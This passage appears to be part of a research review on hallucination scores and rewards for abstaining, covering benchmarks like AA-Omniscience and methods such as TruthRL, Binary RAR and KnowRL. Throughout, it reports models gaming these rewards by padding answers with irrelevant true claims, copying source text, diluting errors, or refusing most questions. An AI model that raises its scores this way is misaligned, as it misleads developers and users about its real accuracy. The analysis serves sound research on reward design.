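One objection is that hallucination is inevitable however outputs are scored. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match a computable standard of truth on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two positions are compatible if the proof only rules out a model that answers everything correctly. Kalai and colleagues also argue that better accuracy won't solve the problem, because some questions have no available answer and a model will always need to decline some questions.

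*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* mentions training on human feedback as another possible cause, because it rewards answers that people like, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Changing how benchmarks treat abstention would do little to stop a model from confirming a user's mistake.

It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from incentives. A model may invent a reference because it can't retrieve the real one or because training has discouraged it from declining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without separating them empirically. The paper proposes comparing questions about obscure but real items with unanswerable ones. The model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest response differs.

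Kalai and colleagues concede that their proposal is artificial in one respect, since users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. The right confidence threshold also varies, because a wrong guess about an acronym does little harm, while one about a lift's capacity could injure somebody. Sorting responses into right, wrong and declined ignores useful hedges such as "probably Lyme Regis", and it suits short answers better than long ones that are partly right.

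### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, applies a penalty of 1. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original set of 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no search tools, and the prompt says that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. It doesn't state the exact penalty, so this is only partly an open rubric. An LLM judge sorts the responses into $c$ correct, $m$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions. The two main scores are

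$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{c-i}{c+m+i+a} \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{m+i+a}$$

The denominator of the hallucination rate contains only the responses that were not correct. The rate therefore measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, not how often its answers are wrong.

The current results, in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, show how much this matters. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads on both net score, with 67, and accuracy, with 79%. The page's summary doesn't give its hallucination rate, but the rate follows from these two figures:

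$$\text{wrong answers} = 79 - 67 = 12\% \qquad \text{implied hallucination rate} = \frac{12}{100-79} \approx 57\%$$

This 57% is derived from rounded published scores, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%. Of every 100 questions, the model gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, and declines or partly answers the other 9. If it declined all 9, about 13% of its answers would be wrong, far below 57%.

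Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model with about 1.7 billion parameters, is third at 8%, so 92% of the responses it didn't get right were abstentions or partial answers. If it got 5% of all questions right (an invented figure), it would get 7.6% wrong, and its net score would be −2.6. A model that declined every question would do better on both measures, with a net score of 0 and a hallucination rate of 0%.

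A model's hallucination rate can even rise because the model has learned more. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to 5 of the 9 questions it doesn't fully answer, it would still give 12 wrong answers, but its implied hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 75% (12 out of 16). Its net score would rightly improve from 67 to 72. Comparisons of hallucination rates should therefore also include accuracy or the share of all questions each model gets wrong.

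Net scores have risen a lot since the benchmark's launch in November 2025. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8 and only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The current version is harder because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

The net score still fixes the threshold at 50%. If someone wanted to deduct nine points for each wrong answer and award one for each right answer, Claude Fable 5.2's 79 right and 12 wrong answers would total −29 points, and declining every question would be better. This assumes the model would answer the same way if told about the higher penalty, which the benchmark doesn't test.

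### Changing the reward for abstaining

When the score is used as a reward in GRPO, the threshold takes effect because training compares each answer's reward with its group's average. If a right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, that average is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones. An abstention is therefore above average only if the group contains more wrong answers than right ones. For example, a group with one right answer, two wrong answers and one abstention averages −0.25, so training makes abstaining more likely, whereas two right, one wrong and one abstention average +0.25, which makes it less likely.

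Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared this "ternary" reward with a binary one that gave −1 to wrong answers and abstentions alike. (A binary reward for not contradicting the evidence would treat abstention differently, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing.) They trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions from CRAG, a benchmark that supplies retrieved documents, and also tried other rewards for abstaining. The figures follow from their published scores:

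| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (binary) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 (ternary) | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The binary reward almost eliminated abstention, as the theory predicts. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to 0 replaced about 24 answers per 100 questions with abstentions, and the changes in the table imply that only 16% of those answers would have been right. Raising it again, to +0.5, replaced about 10 more, of which 63% would have been right. Declining those 10 answers makes sense at a threshold of 75% but not at 50%. The rows come from separate training runs, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the model learned to decline its less reliable answers first.

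Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but their main measure follows the same rule as the ternary reward, subtracting wrong answers from right ones and giving abstentions nothing. If each abstention earned half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2. The best reward depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which an experiment can't determine.

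The ternary reward also led to fewer needless abstentions than R-Tuning, which teaches a model to abstain using examples of questions it has failed to answer. After R-Tuning on CRAG, the same Llama model declined 91.3% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and solved 2.4%. When trained with the ternary reward, it declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

Other models respond less smoothly. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, varied the abstention reward for two small models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options, to which they added "I don't know":

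| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 3.3 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41% |

The first row makes sense because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining never scores better than guessing. A plausible explanation for Granite's collapse is that it got only about 47% right before training when it had to answer everything. At a threshold of 50% or more, it would therefore score worse by answering everything than by answering nothing, and it could gain from answering only if it could separate its good answers from its bad ones. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are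 equal, so training has no signal to bring the answers back. Qwen, which started at 67.5%, kept answering.

Jha and colleagues used only about 100 test questions, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. But Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstention is far too large to be chance, so a developer can't safely copy a reward value from one model to another.

Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach a model to abstain. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite originally said "I don't know" in 0.03% of its responses, so training had almost no abstentions to reward. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it got 66% of the problems right and 34% wrong, and declined none. In another run, the researchers first trained Granite on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward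 of −0.5, it got 35% right and 26% wrong, and declined 39%. Per 100 problems, it gave 8 fewer wrong answers and 31 fewer right ones than the model that never abstained.

### Training the model or filtering its answers

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and withhold its doubtful answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, October 2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3 14B. The prompt stated a threshold $t$, and a right answer earned $1-t$, a wrong answer lost $t$ and an abstention scored 0. This is the penalty rule from the start on a different scale.

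The simpler filter asked the original model whether its own answer was true, and converted the probability of "True" into an estimate of being right using 500 other questions. The "selector" was a copy of the model that the researchers trained to recognise right answers from 8,000 labelled examples. Both filters released an answer only if its estimated probability of being right exceeded the threshold. These are averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85 on 2,000 trivia questions, with the first three columns derived from the published coverage and error rates:

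| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3% | 34.1% | 20.6% | −0.141 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 21.5% | 6.1% | 72.4% | +0.009 |
| Simple filter | 15.6% | 4.6% | 79.8% | +0.024 |
| Trained selector | 26.4% | 4.5% | 69.1% | +0.042 |
| Always abstain | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The selector gave more right answers than the simple filter, with about the same number of wrong ones. It also adapted to the stakes, answering about 41% of questions when the threshold was 0.65 and 21% when it was 0.85. In the best reinforcement learning variant, that share fell by only 2 percentage points, so the model had become more cautious in general without learning to follow the stated threshold.

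Reinforcement learning might have done better with more training. Each run used 504 questions, while the selector learned from 2,000, and the differences between the four variants changed direction between runs. The model also learns nothing about the threshold from a group in which every response is an answer, because a higher threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount and leaves the advantages unchanged.

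Earlier experiments by Terven and colleagues support the point about incentives. They trained three models with the penalty rule and, separately, with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else. On both test sets, all three models scored 0.13 to 0.45 higher when trained with the penalty rule. Part of this gain is expected, because the test used the same rule.

None of the methods worked on a second set of questions, which people had typed into Google. The selector scored −0.012 there and the best reinforcement learning variant −0.023, so declining every question would have scored better than either. The researchers had used trivia questions to convert the selector's estimates into probabilities, and those probabilities were probably too high for the Google questions.

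Grading errors also shift the threshold. Terven and colleagues marked an answer right only if it matched a listed answer, apart from details such as punctuation. A reviewer working from labels that ChatGPT proposed found that 40 of 62 answers marked wrong were right. The researchers didn't choose the sample at random, so this isn't a general error rate, and correcting those labels left the selector's lead on the trivia questions almost unchanged. But if a strict grader rejects one right answer in five, even an answer that is certainly right has only an 80% chance of earning credit, so at a threshold of 0.85 saying "I don't know" always has the higher expected score. A lenient grader encourages guessing. If it accepts one wrong answer in five, then at a nominal threshold of 0.5 answering has the higher expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 37.5%.

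## What does a model learn when a hallucination score is its reward?

A reward for abstaining mainly affects whether a model answers a short question. In a long answer, the model can also vary how many claims it makes, how general they are and whether it copies them from a source. Changing any of these can improve its hallucination score without making it more accurate.

The earlier answer about Mary Anning makes three supported claims and one false claim, that she died in London. The table shows how different edits to that answer would change three possible rewards. Factual precision is $F/T$, where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ is the number of claims checked. A smoothed version is $F/(T+1)$. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the evidence, and 0 otherwise.

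| Edit | Precision | Smoothed precision | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Correct the false claim | 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Delete the false claim | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Delete everything except one true claim | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Keep the error and add 16 true but general claims | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Answer "I don't know" instead | undefined | 0 | 1 |

When precision is the reward, an answer with a single correct claim scores as high as a fully corrected one. Smoothing removes this tie, but padding then raises the reward more than any other edit, including correcting the error. An all-or-nothing reward doesn't favor padding, but it gives a refusal the maximum score. Models in the experiments below learned versions of all three strategies.

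### Padding and drifting off topic

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, who work at Meta, built their reward on smoothed precision:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{judge prefers the answer to the base model's}]$$

VeriScore supplies $F$ and $T$. The logarithm rewards detail, but each further supported claim adds less than the one before. The last term is $\mu$ if the base model (the model before this training), acting as judge, prefers the answer to one of its own, and 0 otherwise. The researchers call this term relevance, although the judge also considers general quality. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much the two extra terms count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

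An answer from an early experiment shows why they wanted the last term. When asked who Leon Wildes was (a lawyer best known for defending John Lennon against deportation), the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The reply had high precision and plenty of detail. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same accurate encyclopaedia article and score well on both precision and detail.

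To test each term, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with different versions of the reward. They first fine-tuned it on the most accurate of its own answers to about 3,000 questions, then ran reinforcement learning on another 4,000. The table gives averages over six long-answer benchmarks. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's.

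| Reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
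| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone more than halved the number of unsupported claims, but GPT-4o preferred the base model's answers more often than not. Adding the detail term to the reward produced the model with the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. A developer who tracked only the hallucination score would have chosen this model, but the researchers found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both the precision and the detail of its answers.

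With the relevance term in place of the detail term, precision was 1.6 points lower than with the precision reward alone, and the win rate was 10.9 points higher. The researchers chose this version as their main model. Length alone doesn't explain GPT-4o's preferences, since the model with the most supported claims had a win rate below 50%.

The precision reward didn't make the answers less detailed, although rewards for precision often do. Smoothing is a likely reason. Training started from a fine-tuned model that averaged 17.5 supported claims per answer, and $F/(T+1)$ rises with the number of claims even if precision stays the same.

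The arithmetic also suggests why a relevance weight of 0.1 can be enough in one version and too little in another. Suppose an answer has 30 supported claims out of 40, roughly the average after training for precision. Adding 20 true but general claims would raise its smoothed precision from 0.73 to 0.82. If the padding also made the judge switch to the base model's answer, the model would lose 0.1:

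| Weight on detail | Gain from 20 padded claims | Loss if the judge switches | Does padding pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.088 | 0.1 | no |
| 0.01 | 0.093 | 0.1 | no |
| 0.1 | 0.138 | 0.1 | yes |

This agrees with the ablation. Of the three rewards that included the relevance term, only the one with the larger detail weight had a win rate below 50%. The example is simplified, because the judge might tolerate some padding or might already prefer the base model's answer, and in either case the padding would not be penalized.

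Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on a fixed set of better and worse answers. They paired answers of similar length that differed in precision. DPO's precision of 67.8% almost matched their main model's, but its win rate was only 37.8%. They think the main model did better both because its reward was fuller and because reinforcement learning keeps grading the model's latest answers. In the ablation, reinforcement learning for precision alone had a win rate 5.7 points higher than DPO's, and adding the relevance term raised it by another 10.9 points, so the fuller reward seems to account for most of the gap.

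The evidence for these gains comes entirely from automatic scores. The researchers did no human validation, citing an estimate of $4 to check one long answer. At that price, checking one model's answers to the 183 biography questions would cost about $730. They acknowledge that the model may have adapted to VeriScore's quirks. To reduce this risk, they used different models inside VeriScore for training and evaluation, but both versions still count a true, irrelevant claim as a success.

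### Diluting the errors

A model penalized for its hallucination rate can also lower that rate by padding its answers with true statements. *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in the training of a medical model. An answer with 2 errors in 10 claims has a hallucination rate of 20%. Adding 30 harmless true statements lowers the rate to 5%, but the patient still reads both errors. The paper also warns that a strict penalty can lead the model to write short, cautious answers and stop attempting difficult reasoning.

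Their reward has a task score, based on a list of medical criteria, and a penalty for claims that medical sources refute or can't settle. Before computing the penalty, a program groups claims with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, so repeating a true statement in other words no longer dilutes the errors. It then weights each claim by its similarity to the closest sentence in the answer:

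$$R_{\text{fact}} = -\frac{\text{total weight of refuted or uncertain claims}}{\text{total weight of all claims}}$$

The weights are meant to make errors in central statements count more than errors in marginal ones. They may not, since a trivial claim also closely resembles the sentence it came from. Grouping also doesn't stop a model from diluting its errors with 30 different true statements, which still cut the penalty from 0.20 to 0.05 if all the weights are equal.

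The other safeguard is a gate, which applies the penalty only to answers that already do well on the task:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + g \cdot R_{\text{fact}} \qquad g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(R_{\text{task}} - 0.85)/0.2}}$$

The gate $g$ is close to 0 when the task score is below 0.75 and close to 1 when it is above 0.95. This lets the model learn to reason before the penalty takes full effect. The total reward then depends on the task score and the weighted share of failed claims like this:

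| Task score | Gate | Reward if 5% of claims fail | Reward if 20% fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

With few errors, a better answer earns more. With a failure rate of 20%, raising the task score from 0.75 to 0.95 earns almost nothing, because the growing penalty cancels the gain. The gate therefore suits a model that is already fairly accurate, as this one was:

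| Version of Baichuan-M3 | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| without the factuality reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| with the factuality reward | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

The reward nearly halved both kinds of failed claim and lowered the score on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, by about one point. In a separate comparison, a constant penalty suppressed hallucinations about as well as the gated reward but made medical reasoning much worse. With a reward for the task alone, the hallucination rate rose to about 8%. The comparison tested grouping, weighting and gating together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

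The checker made some mistakes that could matter in medicine. To save time during training, it reused earlier verdicts for claims with similar wording. Dou and colleagues note that it could treat two claims with slightly different doses as equivalent. They used live searches for the final evaluation.

### Short answers and refusals

A reward that gives no partial credit can remove the benefit of padding an answer. Chen, Asai and colleagues used one called binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). It gives the whole answer 1 point if their contradiction check, described earlier, finds no contradictions, and 0 otherwise. Adding true statements can't raise the score of an answer that contains an error, and each added statement could introduce one.

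They trained Qwen3 8B with this reward and two alternatives: a grade from 0 to 10 by a general LLM judge, and the share of claims that VeriScore found correct. For long answers, the table gives the share of claims that the evidence didn't support, averaged over two benchmarks. For short questions, it gives the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's, with a correction for length.

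| Reward | Unsupported claims, long answers | Wrong answers, short questions | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| LLM judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Training with the LLM judge's grade as the reward made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the grade by only 0.1 out of 10, because the judge gave more weight to coverage. In long answers, the VeriScore reward reduced hallucination almost as much as Binary RAR did, but the model's AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points. The VeriScore-trained model gave vaguer, higher-level descriptions, and the researchers say that such a reward encourages irrelevant facts and trivially true statements.

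Binary RAR mostly removed wrong claims. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The number of incorrect claims therefore fell from about 21 to about 5.

On short questions, the model learned to abstain. PopQA asks about people, places and other subjects of varying fame, and GPQA consists of difficult science questions. These figures follow from the published error rates, abstentions and accuracy:

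| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA before training | 20.4% | 71.2% | 8.4% |
| PopQA after Binary RAR | 18.0% | 26.8% | 55.2% |
| GPQA before training | 48.8% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPQA after Binary RAR | 44.2% | 28.3% | 27.5% |

On PopQA, the model declined about 47 more questions in every 100 and gave only 2 or 3 fewer right answers. When the prompt ruled out abstaining, its accuracy on both benchmarks was slightly higher than before, so it could still produce the right answers. The other rewards led to fewer abstentions. We estimate that the VeriScore model declined about 37% of PopQA questions and the LLM judge's model about 12%, using accuracy without abstention to estimate how many answers were right.

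This selective behaviour depends on the KL penalty as well as the reward. A right answer and "I don't know" both earn 1, and a wrong answer earns 0, so a model that always abstained would get the maximum reward. Answering would match that only if the model were 100% confident. The KL penalty holds the model close to its original behaviour, which makes it worthwhile to keep giving answers that are probably right.

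In one experiment with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the model earned the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. The experiment probably used the smaller Qwen3 4B, because the main run of the 8B model used 0.001 without this problem. A coefficient that is safe for one model may be too low for another.

The researchers also stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. This makes the small losses under Binary RAR somewhat less impressive, because the rule limits how much a model can deteriorate. The VeriScore run, which they stopped at half the usual number of steps, still lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score.

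The binary scale wasn't sufficient by itself. Chen, Asai and colleagues tried three variants, and each gave a worse balance of accuracy and usefulness:

- A pass for any answer with a VeriScore of at least 0.5 remained sensitive to the style of the answer.
- The share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict led to correct statements that were less relevant.
- A grade from 0 to 10 from the same checker led the model to exploit the checker's preference for certain styles.

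Their conclusion is that a reward needs both the binary scale and a check of the answer as a whole.

Chen, Asai and colleagues cite Meta's reward as the precedent for their VeriScore baseline, but they describe only the share of correct claims and mention no term for detail or relevance. The baseline therefore seems to match Meta's precision-only reward, which also lowered the win rate in Meta's ablation. If so, Binary RAR has beaten the version that Meta's researchers rejected, and the experiment doesn't show whether it would beat the version they recommend. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which compares another training method with both rewards, describes a VeriScore baseline that does include detail and relevance.

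The published gains don't settle the question, because the models, questions and checkers were different. The hallucination rate fell from 55.0% to 31.9% for Meta's main model, a relative drop of 42%, and from 61.9% to 37.5% with Binary RAR, a relative drop of 39%.

### Copying the source

A model that has documents to work from can also raise its score by copying sentences from them. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, rewarded models for the share of sentences that the retrieved passages supported. A copied sentence almost always counts as supported. In one set of human labels, 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves were unsupported by the passages, compared with 1.9% of those they copied.

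If $\rho$ is the share of copied sentences, $s_c$ the share of those that the passages support and $s_a$ the same share for the model's own sentences, then

$$\text{reward} = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

With the human figures, a model that copies 40% of its sentences scores about 0.92, and one that copies 70% scores 0.95. The reward rises even though the sentences the model writes itself are no more reliable.

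Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 9B with this reward, then repeated the training with either a KL penalty or a penalty for copying. The results below are for ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. A sentence is "empty" if the question alone supports it, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. The last column gives the score for including the expected short answers.

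| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| With KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the reward alone, the model learned to give answers of about 14 words, mostly copied. Plain precision encourages such short answers because a single supported sentence gets the maximum score. With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its original level, but the model refused more than twice as often and wrote more empty sentences. Penalising copying directly made it refuse most questions. Every version raised the reward but gave fewer of the expected answers than the untrained model.

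Part of the problem is that GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. The researchers calculated which sentences GRPO would make more likely in samples from untrained models. Among the sentences whose probability would change, GRPO would reinforce 75.5% of the supported sentences that models wrote themselves, but also 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the empty ones.

The proposed alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence earns credit only if the passages support it, the question alone doesn't, and the model didn't copy it. Training then compares each sentence with all the other sentences sampled for that question. Copied and empty sentences get zero credit, just as unsupported ones do, so training never makes them more likely.

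In tests on four models and five datasets, the method lowered the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported sentences by a median of 46%. It didn't increase copying, empty sentences or refusals in any of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Two LLM judges rated the answers about as good overall as those the models gave before this training. The method assumes that copying is undesirable, so a lawyer who wants the exact wording of a clause would need a different reward.

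### Rewarding what an answer covers

A developer can also reward the model for including particular facts, instead of blocking each kind of evasion. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a checklist of facts for each training question. They sampled eight answers from the base model, extracted the claims and kept the important ones that Wikipedia supported, so the checklist contains facts the model could already state. The model gets no credit for true statements that aren't on it, unlike with Meta's detail term, which counts supported claims.

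Their reward combines the share of the checklist that an answer covers, the accuracy of what it says about those facts, and a truthfulness score for all its claims. A small model trained on the Wikipedia verdicts supplies the truthfulness score, so no searches are necessary during training. All versions also included a small reward for general quality and a penalty for excessive length. These are the results for Qwen2.5 14B, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, with a maximum of 100%:

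| Reward | Recall, LongWiki | Precision, LongWiki | Win rate, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 43.5% | |
| Checklist only | 67.8% | 42.4% | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 68.1% | 55.2% | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 36.9% | 72.4% | 36.8% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone gave by far the highest precision, but the model left out many of the facts it had previously included. Rewarding the checklist alone did little to improve accuracy. Using both rewards raised precision by almost 12 points without reducing recall. The win rates were very high partly because the opponent was weak. It was a base model that hadn't learned to follow instructions and relied on ten examples in its prompt.

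Li and colleagues also tried adding a simple count of claims to the reward, and got the opposite result from Meta. With FActScore's precision alone as the reward, their trained model won 29.6% of comparisons on LongFact with the instruction-following model it started from. Adding the number of claims raised the win rate to 70.3%, and the checklist reward did better still, at 79.3%. In Meta's ablation, adding detail to precision lowered the win rate from 43.5% to 36.9%. A higher claim count can evidently mean either a fuller answer or a padded one. The two experiments used different starting models, opponents and other training settings, so we can't tell which difference caused the opposite results.

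The checklist depends on what the base model knows, because it can't reward a true fact missing from all eight sampled answers. Wikipedia also has to cover the subject. Preparing the checklists and the truthfulness model took 20 hours, but developers can reuse them in later training runs. With parallel processing, computing the reward for one answer took about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for VeriScore.

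### Rewarding the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a reward can also depend on whether that reasoning is accurate, in the hope that a model which reasons from true statements will make fewer false ones in its answer. The reward in *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) was the sum of three scores: the share of claims in the reasoning that a knowledge base supported, a point for the right format (or −1 for the wrong one), and a score for the answer. A right answer earned 2, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. On the answer score alone, answering has a higher expected score than refusing only if the model is more than two-thirds likely to be right.

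They tested a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 300 questions from SimpleQA:

| | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.7% | 78.0% | 20.3% |
| After training | 1.7% | 57.7% | 40.7% |

The entire reduction in wrong answers came from refusals. The model answered five questions correctly before training and five afterwards. The reduction is useful if wrong answers are harmful, but the reward for refusing could explain it without any improvement in reasoning.

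Ren and colleagues also trained models with TruthRL, which uses the ternary reward described earlier and doesn't check the reasoning. TruthRL left 61.0% of this model's answers wrong, slightly more than KnowRL did. On another 7-billion-parameter model, TruthRL did better, with 56.0% wrong compared with 60.3% for KnowRL. Checking the reasoning therefore had no consistent advantage on these questions.

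Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, used the reasoning check differently. An entailment model, Vectara's HHEM, compares each sentence of the reasoning with evidence from Wikipedia. Training makes a sentence less likely if the evidence contradicts it, even in an above-average answer, and more likely if the evidence supports it, even in a below-average answer. Sentences that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts, such as "Wait", become more likely if the answer is above average and less likely if it is below average.

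After Qwen2.5 7B was trained on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems, its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Its accuracy on HaluEval, where the model has to pick the correct one of two answers, rose from 48.0% to 83.0%. Its mathematics scores also improved.

To isolate the effect of the sentence-level adjustment, Li and Ng compared the full method with training that rewarded only correct final answers and with a version that added the average factuality score to that reward. The full method did better than both on HaluEval, which is good evidence that it matters where in an answer the reward is applied. However, HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise hallucinations, not whether it avoids writing them. The reasoning was about as long as with the answer-only reward, so there was no sign that the model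 had padded it with easy true sentences.

### Do the gains hold up?

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including Meta's and KnowRL, but could not fully reproduce any of them. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and tested the resulting models on the same four benchmarks. Apart from two results on long answers, they found no significant improvement over the original model.

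Amatya and colleagues' attempt at Meta's method is too limited to refute it. They used a tenth of the published training and adjusted only a small add-on to the model. Precision rose from 35.8% to 36.9% on biographies and from 61.9% to 64.7% on a set of general requests, while the number of supported claims fell on both. The reward hardly changed during training, so the model may not have learned enough to show the reward's effect. Their first run accidentally omitted the relevance term. A second run that included it behaved the same, which is also hard to interpret after so little training.

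The results for KnowRL are more worrying. Training collapsed into refusals whenever Amatya and colleagues used the learning rate in the released code or skipped the preparatory fine-tuning. The model Ren and colleagues released declined most SimpleQA questions. Its reported score rose from 2.0 to 5.7, but the score excludes refusals, so it can rise merely because a model answers fewer questions. KnowRL's reward also transferred poorly to requests for long answers, which the trained model answered at length but imprecisely.

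The reproduction of FLAME, a 2024 method that uses preference pairs ranked by precision, showed the trade-off more clearly. The reproduced model's precision on biographies was 54.2%, higher than the published 47.9%, but it won only 37.7% of comparisons with a model trained without the factuality steps. The FLAME paper had reported winning 51.2% and concluded that improving factuality did not reduce helpfulness.

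Amatya and colleagues also looked for true statements that didn't help answer the question. They found some in 36% of the biographies from the model trained with Meta's reward. When they excluded irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. Some published gains in precision are small enough that a difference in padding could explain them.

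## What does a model learn when relevance and fluency scores are its reward?

Adding a relevance term to the reward kept Meta's model from drifting off topic, so these scores can improve training. But a model can also learn to exploit their faults. The earliest clear evidence of this comes from summarisers trained on ROUGE, the word-overlap score.

### ROUGE as a reward

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, first trained a model to predict each next word of human-written summaries of news articles. They then continued with reinforcement learning. For each article, the model wrote one summary by picking words partly at random and another by always picking the most probable word. If the random one had the higher ROUGE-L score, training made it more likely, and if it had the lower score, less likely. A third version combined this with the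 original word prediction. People then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

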